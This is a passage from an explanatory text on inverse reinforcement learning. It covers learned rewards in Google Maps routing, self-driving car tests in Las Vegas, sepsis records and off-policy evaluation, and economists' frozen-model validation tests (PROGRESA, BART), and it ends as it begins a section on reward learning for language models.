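Real applications combine many of these difficulties. The demonstrators are people, and nobody knows the true reward, so researchers can't calculate transfer regret. They have to use other measures, such as how well predictions match recorded behaviour or how often a safety driver takes control of a car.

### A reward for the world's roads

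In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) learned a reward for suggesting routes on a network of about 200 million states, roughly 600 times as many as in the Pittsburgh taxi study. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto the next segment. The reward depends on features such as predicted travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. Google Maps can then suggest the route with the highest total reward.

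The demonstrations were trips made with the app's navigation on over a two-week period. The researchers split them by date into 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation. The average drive was 9.7 km long and covered about 100 road segments. A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the real one exactly.

By that standard, always predicting the fastest route gave an accuracy of 0.3891 worldwide. Hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 0.4283. The learned reward reached 0.4958, which is nearly 7 more correct trips in every hundred than with the hand-tuned penalties. No method could reach 1, because people travelling between the same two places don't all take the same route.

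This is strong evidence for the predictive claim, but only for the same roads and the same two weeks. Many people repeat their journeys, so the same commuter could appear in both the training and the validation data.

Learning a reward was also more practical than learning a policy, which has to specify what to do on every segment for every possible destination. A table of policies would need about 200 million times as many entries as a table of rewards. With a reward, the company can calculate and store one score for each turn, then use an ordinary route-finding algorithm for any destination. This is a limited form of transfer, since each destination is a new task on the same roads. But the study didn't hold out any destinations for testing, so its results don't show how well the reward works for new ones.

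### How far ahead drivers plan

The maximum-entropy model can break down on a road network because routes can contain loops. If every junction offers two roads and every segment has a reward of −c, there are 2ⁿ paths of length n, each with a weight of exp(−cn), and their total weight is (2e⁻ᶜ)ⁿ. When c is less than about 0.69, this total grows with n, so the normalizing constant Z is infinite and the model no longer gives valid probabilities. Barnes and colleagues found that training became unstable when rewards were close to zero, and they proved that a general version of this condition was responsible.

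Their alternative assumes that a driver chooses noisily among all routes for the next H segments and then takes the best route from there. Setting H to 10 gave the highest accuracy, and training was 70% faster than with the maximum-entropy model. They suggest that people may plan this way. The evidence for that is weak, because in nine test cities the method's lead over the maximum-entropy model was only 0.0023, or about one trip in 430. The p-value for that difference was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

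### Parameters that belong to one road

The form of the reward mattered much more than the planning model. The table shows driving accuracy in the nine cities, with H-step planning for all the learned rewards. Parameter counts are for the worldwide version of each reward.

| Reward | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | – | 0.4034 |
| Hand-tuned penalties | – | 0.4274 |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 0.4552 |
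| Neural network using road features | 144,000 | 0.4626 |
| Separate parameter for each stretch of road | 360 million | 0.4926 |
| Neural network plus separate parameters | 360 million | 0.5030 |

(Strictly, each separate parameter belongs to a permitted move from one road segment to the next.)

The neural network alone achieved 47% of the total improvement over the hand-tuned penalties, while the separate parameters alone achieved 86%. Most of the improvement in prediction is therefore available from parameters that can't transfer to new roads. When a bypass opens, nobody has driven on it yet, so there are no data from which to estimate its parameter, and the learner can rely only on general features such as the speed limit.

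Some of the largest separate parameters also compensated for map errors and had little to do with what drivers like. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. The hand-tuned reward gave the road a large penalty and so favored a long, narrow detour. Drivers went through the gate, so the learner gave that stretch a large bonus that offset the penalty. In Spokane, the map marked a road as open although posts blocked it, and the learner gave it a large penalty.

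These corrections improve predictions, but they describe errors in the map rather than drivers' preferences. If the Nottingham gate were locked, the bonus would still favour that road, and the app could send drivers to a dead end. Correcting the map would be safer because the route planner could then exclude the road whenever the gate was locked. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of transport research, recommends handling all known physical and legal restrictions this way. If an impossible action carries only a finite penalty, the planner can still choose it when the reward elsewhere is large enough.

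### Carrying a reward to another region

Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and learned a separate reward for each. Accuracy fell when they applied one region's reward in another. This is direct evidence against assuming that a learned routing reward works everywhere, even if none of its parameters are tied to particular roads.

The researchers attribute the drop to local preferences, but it could have other causes. An "unpaved" label might mean a smooth gravel road in one country and a muddy track in another. Drivers in both places might dislike mud equally, but the learned penalty for unpaved roads would differ. Errors in the map or in predicted travel times could also vary between regions. Comparing visitors with residents on the same roads would help separate differences between drivers from differences in the data.

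### Routes that an app suggested

The trips in the Google study came from people following the app's navigation, so the demonstrations partly reflect the app's earlier route suggestions. Tran, Bui and Mai point out that routes selected by a platform may not reveal the preferences of the wider population.

Suppose drivers like two routes equally and a navigation app always suggests the first. If 70% of drivers follow the app and the rest choose at random, 85% take the first route. A maximum-entropy learner with λ = 1 would infer that the first route is worth 1.7 more than the second, although drivers have no preference. If the app began suggesting the second route, 85% would take it, but the learned reward would still predict 15%.

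Using the learned reward in the app would make this problem harder to notice. Drivers would follow the new suggestions, so the next set of trips would match the reward more closely whether or not the new routes were better. Barnes and colleagues report no experiment that gave some users the new routes and others the old ones. To separate drivers' preferences from the effect of the app's suggestions, the company could record which routes the app displayed and occasionally randomize their order.

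Route suggestions also change the traffic. Suppose a side street saves two minutes, but every 100 extra cars add one minute to the journey. Once 200 drivers have switched to it, the saving is gone, even though their dislike of delay hasn't changed. Tran, Bui and Mai therefore say that anyone using a learned reward to predict the effect of a policy must feed the predicted choices back into a traffic model and recalculate until the choices and travel times agree.

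### What other transport studies establish

Tran, Bui and Mai reviewed research up to August 2026 and concluded that the evidence is strongest for planning on large networks, learning rewards that depend on context, filling in incomplete journeys and generating daily schedules. It is much weaker for transfer between road networks and for responses to real interventions such as tolls.

They illustrate the difficulty with the example of a driver who avoids a toll road. She may dislike paying, have to drop a child at school by a certain time, lack a suitable vehicle, or not know that the road is quicker. Other drivers may have congested it, or a gap in the GPS record may hide that she used it. A flexible reward can fit all six explanations, but they lead to different predictions about what she would do if the toll were halved.

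*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) tested a narrower kind of transfer, predicting taxi routes to destinations that did not appear in the training data. An adapted form of adversarial IRL, applied to 24,470 trips in Shanghai, gave the best predictions of the methods tested. Behavioural cloning did much worse with 100 or 1,000 training trips, but about as well with 10,000.

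This supports the predictive claim for new destinations in a familiar city. Part of the success may come from the inputs, which included the shortest distance from the driver's current position to the destination. These inputs help guide a model even when the destination is absent from its training data. A new destination could also be one street away from an old one, so Tran, Bui and Mai recommend holding back nearby roads as well.

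The Shanghai results provide less evidence about the learned reward itself, because Zhao and Liang predicted routes with the policy they trained alongside it instead of freezing the reward and training a new policy on it. They also removed a road segment and showed how the predicted routes changed, but they had no data on how real drivers would have responded.

### A learned score in a self-driving car

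*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a system that used a learned reward to drive a car in dense traffic. Researchers at Motional, a self-driving car company, trained it on about 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. They left out lane changes, so the system only had to follow a lane and adjust its speed.

DriveIRL chooses each movement in three steps:

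1. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 ways of continuing along the route, from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. A hand-written safety filter removes unsafe proposals. It checks whether the car could follow a proposal for one second, then brake firmly and stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle braked hard.
3. A neural network scores the remaining proposals, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

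Only the third step uses a learned reward. The network learns it with the maximum-entropy formula, treating the proposal closest to the human driver's movement as the driver's choice. The generator did not propose swerving onto the pavement, so the learned reward never had to rule it out. The results therefore show how well the reward ranks sensible options, but not what would happen if a more powerful planner could search every possible movement for a high score.

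In simulation, the collision rate was 0.003 without the safety filter and 0.001 with it, compared with 0.005 for a standard hand-written rule for following other cars. Even with the filter off, the learned reward still reflected hand-written safety rules, because the researchers had also excluded possibly unsafe proposals when choosing training examples. In a smaller set of simulations, skipping this step raised the collision rate from 0.001 to 0.036, and removing the estimated time to collision from the network's inputs raised it to 0.055. Much of the reward's apparent ability to judge safety therefore depended on choices engineers made by hand.

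On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles without the filter, and the safety driver intervened twice because of undesirable behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 miles and needed no such interventions. These distances are too short to show that the filter helped. At the intervention rate seen without the filter, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing none in 6.9 miles.

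### From simulation to public roads

A longer road test followed in *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which replaced DriveIRL's simple generator with Monte Carlo tree search. The search simulates many sequences of actions and spends more time on the promising ones, using its own hand-written reward for speed, comfort, safe distances and avoiding collisions. It then passes 100 proposals to a neural network, which learned from 1,360 hours of expert driving to choose the most human-like one.

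Tomov and colleagues compared four versions in simulation and on public roads in Las Vegas. A "cut-in" is another vehicle abruptly moving in front of the car. A "takeover" is when the safety driver took control because the car's behaviour seemed unsafe.

| Version | Collisions in 134 simulated cut-ins | Front collisions in 717 detailed simulations | Miles on public roads | Miles per safety takeover |
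|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 31% | 4% | 116 | 7.7 |
| Learned score, simple generator | 34% | 5% | 64 | 1.4 |
| Learned score, simple generator, safety filter | 16% | 3% | 88 | 6.8 |
| Search with learned score | 19% | 3% | 268 | 17.9 |

In the short test in 2022, the version with a safety filter needed no takeovers for undesirable behaviour in 6.9 miles. In the later road test it needed one about every 6.8 miles, so the short test had made it look more reliable than it was. Without the filter, the learned score and simple generator needed 45 takeovers in 64 miles.

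The full system and the simpler version differed much more on the road than in simulation. In the detailed simulations, the full system had a front-collision rate of 3%, compared with 5% for the learned score with a simple generator. On the road, it went about 12 times as far between takeovers. Tomov and colleagues describe the safety improvement as close to two orders of magnitude. That doesn't fit takeovers as a whole, but it does fit those caused by failing to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The simpler version had 25 of these in 64 miles, and the full system had none in 268 miles.

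Part of the gap between the simulation and road results arises because the researchers counted crashes in simulation but safety-driver takeovers on the road. A safety driver takes over when a collision seems likely. When the researchers replayed the takeovers in simulation, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. Takeovers may reflect how safe a passenger feels, but they aren't directly comparable with simulated crashes. They also affected the comfort results, because the safety driver often had to brake suddenly. In simulation, the version with a learned score and simple generator had the fewest jerky movements, but on the road the full system did.

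The versions also used different software to turn the chosen movement into commands for the car. This software took 73 milliseconds on average in the versions with the simple generator and about 15 in those with tree search. The researchers chose the better program for each approach, but the difference makes it harder to tell how much of the result came from the planner.

The fairest test of the learned score compares search alone with search plus the score, since both used the same search method and the same faster program. Each had 15 takeovers, in 116 miles without the score and 268 miles with it, so the score increased the distance between takeovers by a factor of 2.3. With so few takeovers, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 4.8.

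Comfort improved more in the test team's reports than in the car's sensor data. The team reported jerky driving once every 2.8 miles without the score and once every 13.4 miles with it. The sensors recorded sudden taps on the brakes about once every 1.1 miles in both versions, although mild uncomfortable braking was about half as frequent with the score.

These tests support a modest version of the transfer claim. A learned score improved a car's behaviour when the car acted on it, which is better evidence than matching recorded trips. But the demonstrations and tests came from the same city, and the researchers trained a new scoring network for the new generator. Nobody tested a frozen reward in another city or on another kind of vehicle. The tests don't support the preference claim, because the network learned to recognise human-like movement, which includes drivers' habits as well as their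 goals.

### Learning rewards for other robots

Researchers have used IRL with physical robots for about two decades. Phan-Minh and colleagues mention an early application that learned several styles of driving in a car park from a handful of demonstrations. The car park was static, and its developers chose the reward's features by hand.

Helicopter flight is the best-known early example. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues recorded a human pilot and used IRL to help weight 24 features of a reward, such as errors in position and abrupt changes to the controls. The weights the algorithm tried along the way were often unsafe to fly, so the researchers adjusted the weights by hand, guided by the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. With the adjusted weights, the helicopter performed flips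 and rolls. Learning from demonstrations succeeded here, but the result doesn't show that a fully automatic method would have found a safe reward.

Testing a learned reward by training a new policy on it is also difficult on any robot that can injure someone or break, so researchers usually train the policy in simulation and then move it to the robot. A poor result may mean that the reward is wrong, or only that the simulator is inaccurate.

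A second policy, trained in the same simulator on a hand-written score for the task, would help distinguish these causes. Suppose the policy trained on the learned reward succeeds 90% of the time in simulation and 60% on the robot. If the second policy's success rate falls from 92% to 62%, the simulator is probably the cause. If it falls only to 88%, the learned reward probably depends on something that differs between the simulator and the real world. The Las Vegas study comes close to this design, but it did not hold a learned reward fixed while changing the planner.

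### Why nobody can simply try a reward learned from sepsis records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and they adjust the treatment as the patient's condition changes. Hospital records contain thousands of these treatment sequences, which makes sepsis an attractive problem for IRL. Yu, Ren and Liu, for example, applied it in *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2019).

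A researcher can test the predictive claim by checking whether a learned reward predicts treatment decisions for patients left out of training, ideally at another hospital. Testing the transfer claim would mean training a policy on the reward and letting it treat people. If the reward were wrong, patients could die, and no one could undo a bad dose the way a safety driver can correct a car. Hao and colleagues could measure the regret of their sepsis policies only because they used a simulator.

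The records also show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. If a patient got fluids and survived, nobody knows what would have happened without them. A researcher could build a simulator from the records to estimate these missing outcomes, but a policy trained in it might exploit the simulator's mistakes. For example, the policy might choose an untested combination of drugs because the simulator wrongly predicts that it cures every patient.

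Accurately predicting a doctor's choices doesn't show that the learned reward matches the doctor's preferences. A doctor may give a drug because it is best for the patient, because the hospital's protocol requires it, or because a better one is unavailable. If the model leaves out protocols and shortages, the learned reward may include their effects as if they were the doctor's goals.

### The limits of off-policy evaluation

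Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how well a new policy would perform from data collected under an old one. The simplest method gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. If β is the doctors' policy and π is the new one, each patient's outcome gets the weight

[π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / β(a₂|s₂)] × …

with one term for each decision. The weighted average of the outcomes estimates the result of using π.

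This estimate becomes unreliable when there are many decisions. Suppose the new policy always recommends one treatment, and doctors chose that treatment half the time at each of ten decisions. Only one patient in 1,024 would have received the recommended treatment throughout. In a dataset of 20,000 patients, the estimate would depend on about 20 people, and a few unexpected deaths could reverse the conclusion.

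Tran, Bui and Mai describe a family of methods that avoid multiplying so many terms. These methods estimate how often each policy would take action a in state s, and use the ratio

w(s,a) = (frequency under the new policy) / (frequency under the old policy)

to reweight individual decisions instead of whole histories. This can make the estimates more stable, but the records must still contain every combination of state and action that the new policy would use. Tran, Bui and Mai add that this must hold within each relevant group. In medicine, it would not be enough for doctors to have withheld fluids from some patients if they never withheld them from patients in severe shock.

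Missing information can cause errors that more data won't correct. Suppose half the patients are severely ill in a way that doctors can see but the records don't show. A drug raises survival from 60% to 70% for these patients, and from 95% to 97% for the others. Doctors give it to 90% of the severely ill patients and 10% of the others. In the records, 73% of treated patients survive, compared with 92% of untreated ones. Off-policy evaluation would make the drug look dangerous, although it helps both groups.

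Even a perfect estimate of a new policy's outcomes may not test the learned reward. If researchers score the outcomes with that reward, they learn only how well the policy optimizes it. Scoring them by survival instead would show whether the policy saves lives. But doctors also care about pain, side effects and what the patient wants, so a policy could improve survival even if its reward misrepresented the doctors' goals.

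Doctors could compare pairs of treatment histories without knowing how the learned reward ranks them, which would give some evidence for the preference claim. A randomised trial would give much better evidence about patient outcomes, but it would have to be large. If 30% of patients die under normal care, a trial would need about 16,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 28%.

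## Predictions checked against changes that really happened

Economists have estimated a reward from behaviour, used it to predict how people would respond to a change, and compared the prediction with what people did. Most of the navigation and driving studies did not test their rewards this way. Economists have estimated such rewards since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. An early example is John Rust's 1987 model of when a bus depot replaces its engines.

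### The same equations under another name

In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person receives a reward r(s,a) for each action plus a private shock, which she knows and the analyst doesn't. She takes the action with the highest total, including what she expects later. If the shocks are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution with scale λ and mean zero, her expected total before she sees them is

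V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a) / λ)

where the sum runs over the available actions. V, Q and the action probabilities all follow the same equations as in maximum causal entropy IRL. Economists call the reward "utility" and the policy "conditional choice probabilities". They face the same ambiguity about shaping, which they often settle by fixing the utility of one action.

The noise means something different in each account, though. Suppose a driver takes a slower road one day in ten. In the maximum-entropy account this is a random mistake, but in the economists' account she had a reason, such as buying petrol. Both accounts fit her past trips equally well, but their predictions differ if an app warns her that the road is slow. A warning could prevent a mistake, but it wouldn't remove the need for petrol. Tran and colleagues point out in their transport review that different interpretations of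 the noise imply different responses to a change.

### Freeze, predict and compare

The test has four steps:

1. Estimate the reward from data collected before a change, or from people the change did not reach.
2. Freeze everything estimated.
3. Alter the environment to represent the change, and calculate how people with that reward would behave.
4. Compare the prediction with what people actually did.

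Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, trace the use of this design with a randomised trial to a 1985 study by David Wise. Wise estimated a model of housing demand from families who had not been offered a rent subsidy, then predicted the behaviour of families who had. A randomised trial makes failed predictions easier to interpret. Chance decides who is offered the subsidy, so the two groups should have the same mix of preferences, and a miss larger than sampling error points to a fault in the model.

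Withholding the treated group also prevents researchers from adjusting the model to fit the outcomes used to test it. Researchers usually adjust a model until it fits their data, so a good fit to those data is weak evidence for the model. Ordinary fit statistics don't reveal this problem.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, applied the design to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families when their children attended school regularly. Payments rose from 70 pesos a month in third grade to 255 for a girl in ninth grade. With some other aid, the payments came to about a quarter of the average family's income. For the trial, 320 villages received the programme and 186 served as controls.

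In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each older child will attend school, work for pay or stay at home. The researchers estimated the model using data from the control villages in 1997 and 1998 and the treatment villages in 1997, before payments began. None of these families had received a subsidy, and the direct cost of school did not vary in the data.

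They could still predict the subsidy's effect because children's wages varied. A family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned. In a simple case, the child either studies or works, the parents earn y, the child could earn w, and the subsidy is b. The family has y + b if the child studies and y + w if the child works. An unsubsidised family with parental income y + b and a child wage of w − b faces the same two amounts. For example, parents who earn 12,000 pesos a year, with a child who could earn 6,000 and a subsidy of 2,000, should behave like unsubsidised parents who earn 14,000 and whose child could earn 4,000. The full model is more complicated, but it relies on the same variation in wages.

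The table shows school attendance among children aged 12 to 15 in 1998. It gives the trial's effect as a range because the researchers estimated it in three ways: by comparing treatment villages with control villages, by comparing treatment villages with the same villages a year earlier, and by combining the two comparisons.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment villages, predicted | 74.9% | 77.1% |
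| Treatment villages, observed | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Control villages, according to the model | 61.8% | 68.8% |
| Control villages, observed | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Effect of the subsidy, according to the model | 11.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Effect of the subsidy, measured in the trial | 7.9 to 11.5 points | 3.1 to 6.8 points |

The model's most favourable result is that its predicted attendance rates in the treatment villages are within a percentage point of the observed ones. This match overstates the model's accuracy, especially for boys, because the model underestimated attendance without the subsidy and overestimated the subsidy's effect, and the two errors largely cancelled. By two of the three estimates for boys, a forecast of no effect would have been closer to the measured effect than the model's prediction was.

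Todd and Wolpin calculated the effect differently, by subtracting observed attendance without the subsidy from predicted attendance with it. This gave 6.4 to 10.1 points for girls and 7.7 to 10.8 for boys. They acknowledge that the predictions for boys were less accurate. The model was least accurate for teenagers who had finished primary school but fallen behind. It overstated their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

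The trial was also too small for a precise test. The treatment group in 1998 contained 223 girls and 262 boys of this age, so each observed rate has a standard error of almost 3 points, and agreement within one point was partly luck. The poor result for boys may be partly bad luck. The test covered only families without land, and when the researchers included families with land, the measured effect for boys was about as large as for girls.

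Overall, the model predicted the response of girls fairly well and exaggerated that of boys. This is still better evidence of transfer than any withheld set of ordinary observations could provide, because nobody in the estimation data had ever received the subsidy. (These figures come from the 2003 working paper. The final version is Wolpin and Todd (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.)

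### When the withheld group is different

Without a trial, researchers can hold out a group that differs from the rest in a way that matters, such as people in a region with a different policy or at a later stage of life. Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin used such a non-random holdout sample in 1997. They estimated a model of occupational choice from data on American men aged 16 to 26, then predicted the occupations of men from the same and nearby generations at ages 27 to 44.

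As Todd and Wolpin describe the results, the model predicted white-collar employment better than a statistical model without an explicit reward, but it predicted blue-collar employment less well. A version in which the men ignored the future gave implausible forecasts. The test could therefore rule out a badly wrong assumption about planning, but it was less useful for choosing between reasonable models. Careers follow strong trends with age, and a model may forecast well just because it contains those trends.

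Predicting how people will respond to a change in the rules is a harder test. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) used data from before 1982 to predict how many workers at one firm would leave when it offered a retirement bonus to those over 55. Their forward-looking model predicted departures better than a standard statistical one.

When a learned reward fails to predict the behaviour of a withheld group that was not chosen at random, the cause is harder to find than in a randomised trial. The reward may be wrong, or the group may want different things from the people whose behaviour was used to learn it. If both groups have faced similar conditions, comparing their behaviour under those conditions can help distinguish these explanations.

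### The forecast for San Francisco's BART

The most famous forecast of this kind concerned a single choice rather than a sequence, so the same equations apply without the future term. The economist Daniel McFadden and his team surveyed commuters while San Francisco's BART rail system was under construction, and estimated how they weighed cost, travel time, walking and waiting. They then described BART in the same terms and predicted who would use it. In Access Magazine (2002), McFadden reported that the model had predicted BART would carry 6.3% of journeys to work, and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%.

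The model looked less accurate in the original check. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Kenneth Train, 1977) compared the frozen model's predictions with the choices of people surveyed after BART opened. The last two columns below show the same comparison without the option of walking to BART.

| Journey to work | Predicted | Observed | Predicted, no walking to BART | Observed, no walking to BART |
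|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The frozen model predicted a total BART share of 12.3%, almost twice the observed 6.8%. Most of the error came from predicting that too many people would walk to a station. To test the model without this error, Train removed that option from everyone's choices and dropped the four people who had taken it. The resulting figures match the famous ones for every means of transport, so that agreement depends on a correction the researchers could make only after seeing the outcome. McFadden wrote in his Access Magazine article that the team had to some extent been "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated people's willingness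 to walk to public transport.

The error shows what can go wrong when a change adds a new option. The model had a constant for each means of transport to account for everything the researchers had not measured, such as comfort. Nobody had used BART yet, so the researchers gave walking to BART the same constant as walking to a bus. Data from after BART opened showed that the constant for walking to BART should have been significantly lower.

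Train also suspected an error in the description of the environment. The team had built the 1975 bus network from a plan for 1980. They removed the bus lines that didn't exist yet but forgot to lengthen people's walks to the remaining ones. This could explain why the model still predicted too many bus trips after the correction.

### What makes such a test possible, and what can defeat it

To predict the effect of a change, the researcher must be able to express it in the model's terms. The school subsidy met this condition because it changed a family's budget in the same way as differences in income and wages do. Predicting its effect also required assuming that families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's earnings, which they might not do if they regard the subsidy as money for schooling. A welfare payment may carry a stigma, and data from people who have never been offered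 welfare can't show how much they would mind it.

The outcome also has to be something researchers can measure, such as attendance or the number of passengers, so the check can only support the claim that the learned reward predicts behaviour. In the earlier example of the short-sighted traveller, the learned reward predicted her response to roadworks quite well, but an agent optimising it would have gone to the wrong town.

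People may respond to a change before it happens. If the control families in Mexico had expected to join PROGRESA later, some might have kept their children in school, and the estimated reward would have included the effect of that expectation. Todd and Wolpin looked for signs of this by checking whether the model fitted 1998 worse than 1997. It fitted both years about equally well.

A prediction that was correct at first can also become less accurate as people respond to the policy. When more children attend school, fewer are available to work, so employers may raise children's wages. In the model, a 25% rise in those wages reduced the subsidy's long-run effect on years of schooling by 15% for girls and 31% for boys. Preferences may change too. Parents who have seen one daughter finish secondary school may value it more for the next. A fixed reward function would miss this change even if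 it described the parents' preferences perfectly when researchers estimated it.

Success with one policy doesn't validate the model for every other policy. After the test, Todd and Wolpin used the model to compare untried programmes. It predicted that an unconditional grant of 5,000 pesos a year would add only about a fifth as much schooling as the original subsidy, at nine times the cost. This prediction depends heavily on how families respond to income alone, which the trial did not test separately from the reward for attendance.

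Sceptics can also object that successful tests may be more likely to be published. Suppose a worthless model has a 20% chance of landing close to the truth by luck. If ten teams each test one, there is an 89% chance that at least one will succeed, and that team has the most reason to publish. Researchers can also choose which version of a forecast to emphasise within a study, and the BART figures show how much this can matter. Even the Mexican test was not fully blind, since other researchers had reported the trial's effects on enrolment by 2000, though this is not evidence of misconduct. A test would be stronger if researchers published the frozen model and its predictions before anyone knew the outcome.

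### The equivalent test for a learned routing reward

Suppose a researcher learns a routing reward from GPS traces, and the city then closes a bridge for repairs. Before seeing any trips made after the closure, the researcher would freeze the reward's weights (including any for individual roads), the noise level, the planning horizon and the rules for matching GPS points to roads. The researcher would then remove the bridge from the available moves and calculate new routes.

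Travel times need more care because diverted drivers will slow other roads. The researcher could make one prediction using the travel times recorded after the closure and another using times from a traffic model. The first mainly tests the reward, but it isn't a true forecast because the recorded times already reflect how drivers responded. The second tests the reward and the traffic model together, and a city would need both to plan the closure. If only the first prediction succeeds, the traffic model is probably at fault.

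The score should cover the trips that the closure affected. If 2% of all trips used the bridge, a model could get all of those trips wrong and lose only two percentage points of overall accuracy. Drivers also need time to find good alternative routes, so the researcher should decide in advance which weeks to score.

The most important baseline divides the displaced drivers among the remaining routes in proportion to the old shares. If 60% of drivers between two places used the closed bridge, 30% used a second and 10% a third, the baseline sends 75% of the displaced drivers to the second bridge and 25% to the third. In the maximum-entropy model, each route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so deleting some routes leaves the ratios between the others unchanged. If travel times stay the same, a reward that fitted the old shares therefore makes exactly the same prediction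 as the baseline. The learned reward can improve on the baseline only where queues change the travel times, or where too few people made a trip before for their old shares to be reliable.

The same property can cause a recognisable failure. Suppose the three remaining routes have the same reward, and two of them use the second bridge and differ only by one side street. The model sends two-thirds of drivers over the second bridge. But if drivers treat those two routes as one option, only half will cross it.

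Other baselines should include the fastest route, a reward that depends only on travel time, and a behavioural clone that cannot choose the closed bridge. Every method should receive the same travel times. Refitting the reward to half of the drivers after the closure and testing it on the other half would show how much better a prediction could have been. If the average log-probability of the routes taken is −1.20 for the best baseline, −1.00 for the frozen reward and −0.95 for the refitted one, the frozen reward achieves 80% of the refitted reward's improvement over the baseline.

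The researcher should also define failure in advance. The frozen reward would fail if it did no better than proportional reallocation or the clone on affected trips, after accounting for the dependence between trips by the same driver. It would also fail if it predicted traffic on the main diversion less accurately than the baseline did, even if its average score were higher, because the city would act on the traffic prediction.

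A new toll would test the reward more directly, because drivers must trade money against time. But the earlier data must contain variation in cost, such as other tolls, or the reward will have no reliable weight for money. Suppose the learned reward subtracts 0.2 for each minute and 0.4 for each dollar, λ is 1, and drivers divide evenly between two equally fast bridges. If one bridge gets a $3 toll and travel times don't change, the reward predicts that 23% of drivers will still use that bridge.

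But if the free bridge becomes one minute slower relative to the toll bridge for every 10% of drivers who switch to it, the share on the toll bridge settles at about 31%. An analyst who ignored the queues would conclude that the learned weight on money was too high and reduce it from 0.4 to 0.27, although the original reward was right.

Tran and colleagues recommend predicting the effects of tolls and closures without refitting the reward function, but they found little evidence from such tests on real interventions. A single closure also tests only one changed environment, however many trips it affects. A large city closes many roads each year. A researcher could register predictions for all of these closures using the same fixed reward function and publish every result, which would also answer the objection about selective reporting.

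## Rewards inferred from language models and written demonstrations

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats text generation by a language model as a decision process. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The next state is always the old text with the new token added to the end, so the researcher knows the dynamics exactly. In a city, by contrast, a researcher has to estimate how traffic will respond when drivers change their routes.

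This removes the errors that come from misjudging the dynamics, and the same action always leads to the same outcome. Potential shaping is also harmless if the potential is zero once a reply ends, because it then adds the same amount to every reply to a given prompt and can't change which reply is best. These advantages last only while the model writes alone. When a person answers or a software tool returns a result, that response is part of the dynamics, and the researcher can't predict it exactly.

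The reward may also fail to transfer to new prompts and new models. A new prompt is a new starting state, and the reply to it passes through states that no demonstration contains. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens, so the reward has to rely on features that different replies share. Those features may stop indicating quality when the topic changes. A new model trained on the reward may also produce text unlike any earlier model's, including text that the reward overrates.

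Some researchers use IRL on text to infer a reward from good written answers and then train a model on it. This reward only has to lead to better answers. Others infer the reward that an already trained model appears to follow, to inspect the model. In that case, the reward has to show what the model's training encouraged, including anything the developers did not intend.

### Learning from written answers

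Developers usually train a model on written answers by supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes an IRL version that maximises the same likelihood but also requires the policy to be optimal for some reward.

Wulfmeier and colleagues express a similar connection as a loss for each token:

−log π(a|s) + c [log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]²

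The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The expression in brackets is the reward that would explain the model's choice under Cao and colleagues' formula, and c sets how heavily the loss penalises extreme values of that reward. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, training with this loss gave small improvements in task performance and larger ones in the variety of the replies.

Training the model on its own generated text added little to performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that a model cannot delete a bad token, so it cannot fully recover from a mistake. This weakens a usual argument for IRL over cloning, that training on its own behaviour teaches an agent to recover.

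There was no true reward to compare with, so the learned rewards were tested by how well their rankings of replies matched standard quality scores. The rank correlation was 0.64 for one measure of summary quality, 0.43 for translation and only 0.17 for the correctness of maths answers. The same calculation on models fine-tuned in the ordinary way gave correlations near zero. The learned rewards therefore contained some information about quality, but the one for maths was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

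### A reward that favoured long answers

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested what happens when a model optimises such a reward. They described each answer by eight features, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. They then trained a simple classifier to tell 4,000 demonstrations from the model's own answers, and used its output as the reward. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, although the paper's title refers to imitating humans.

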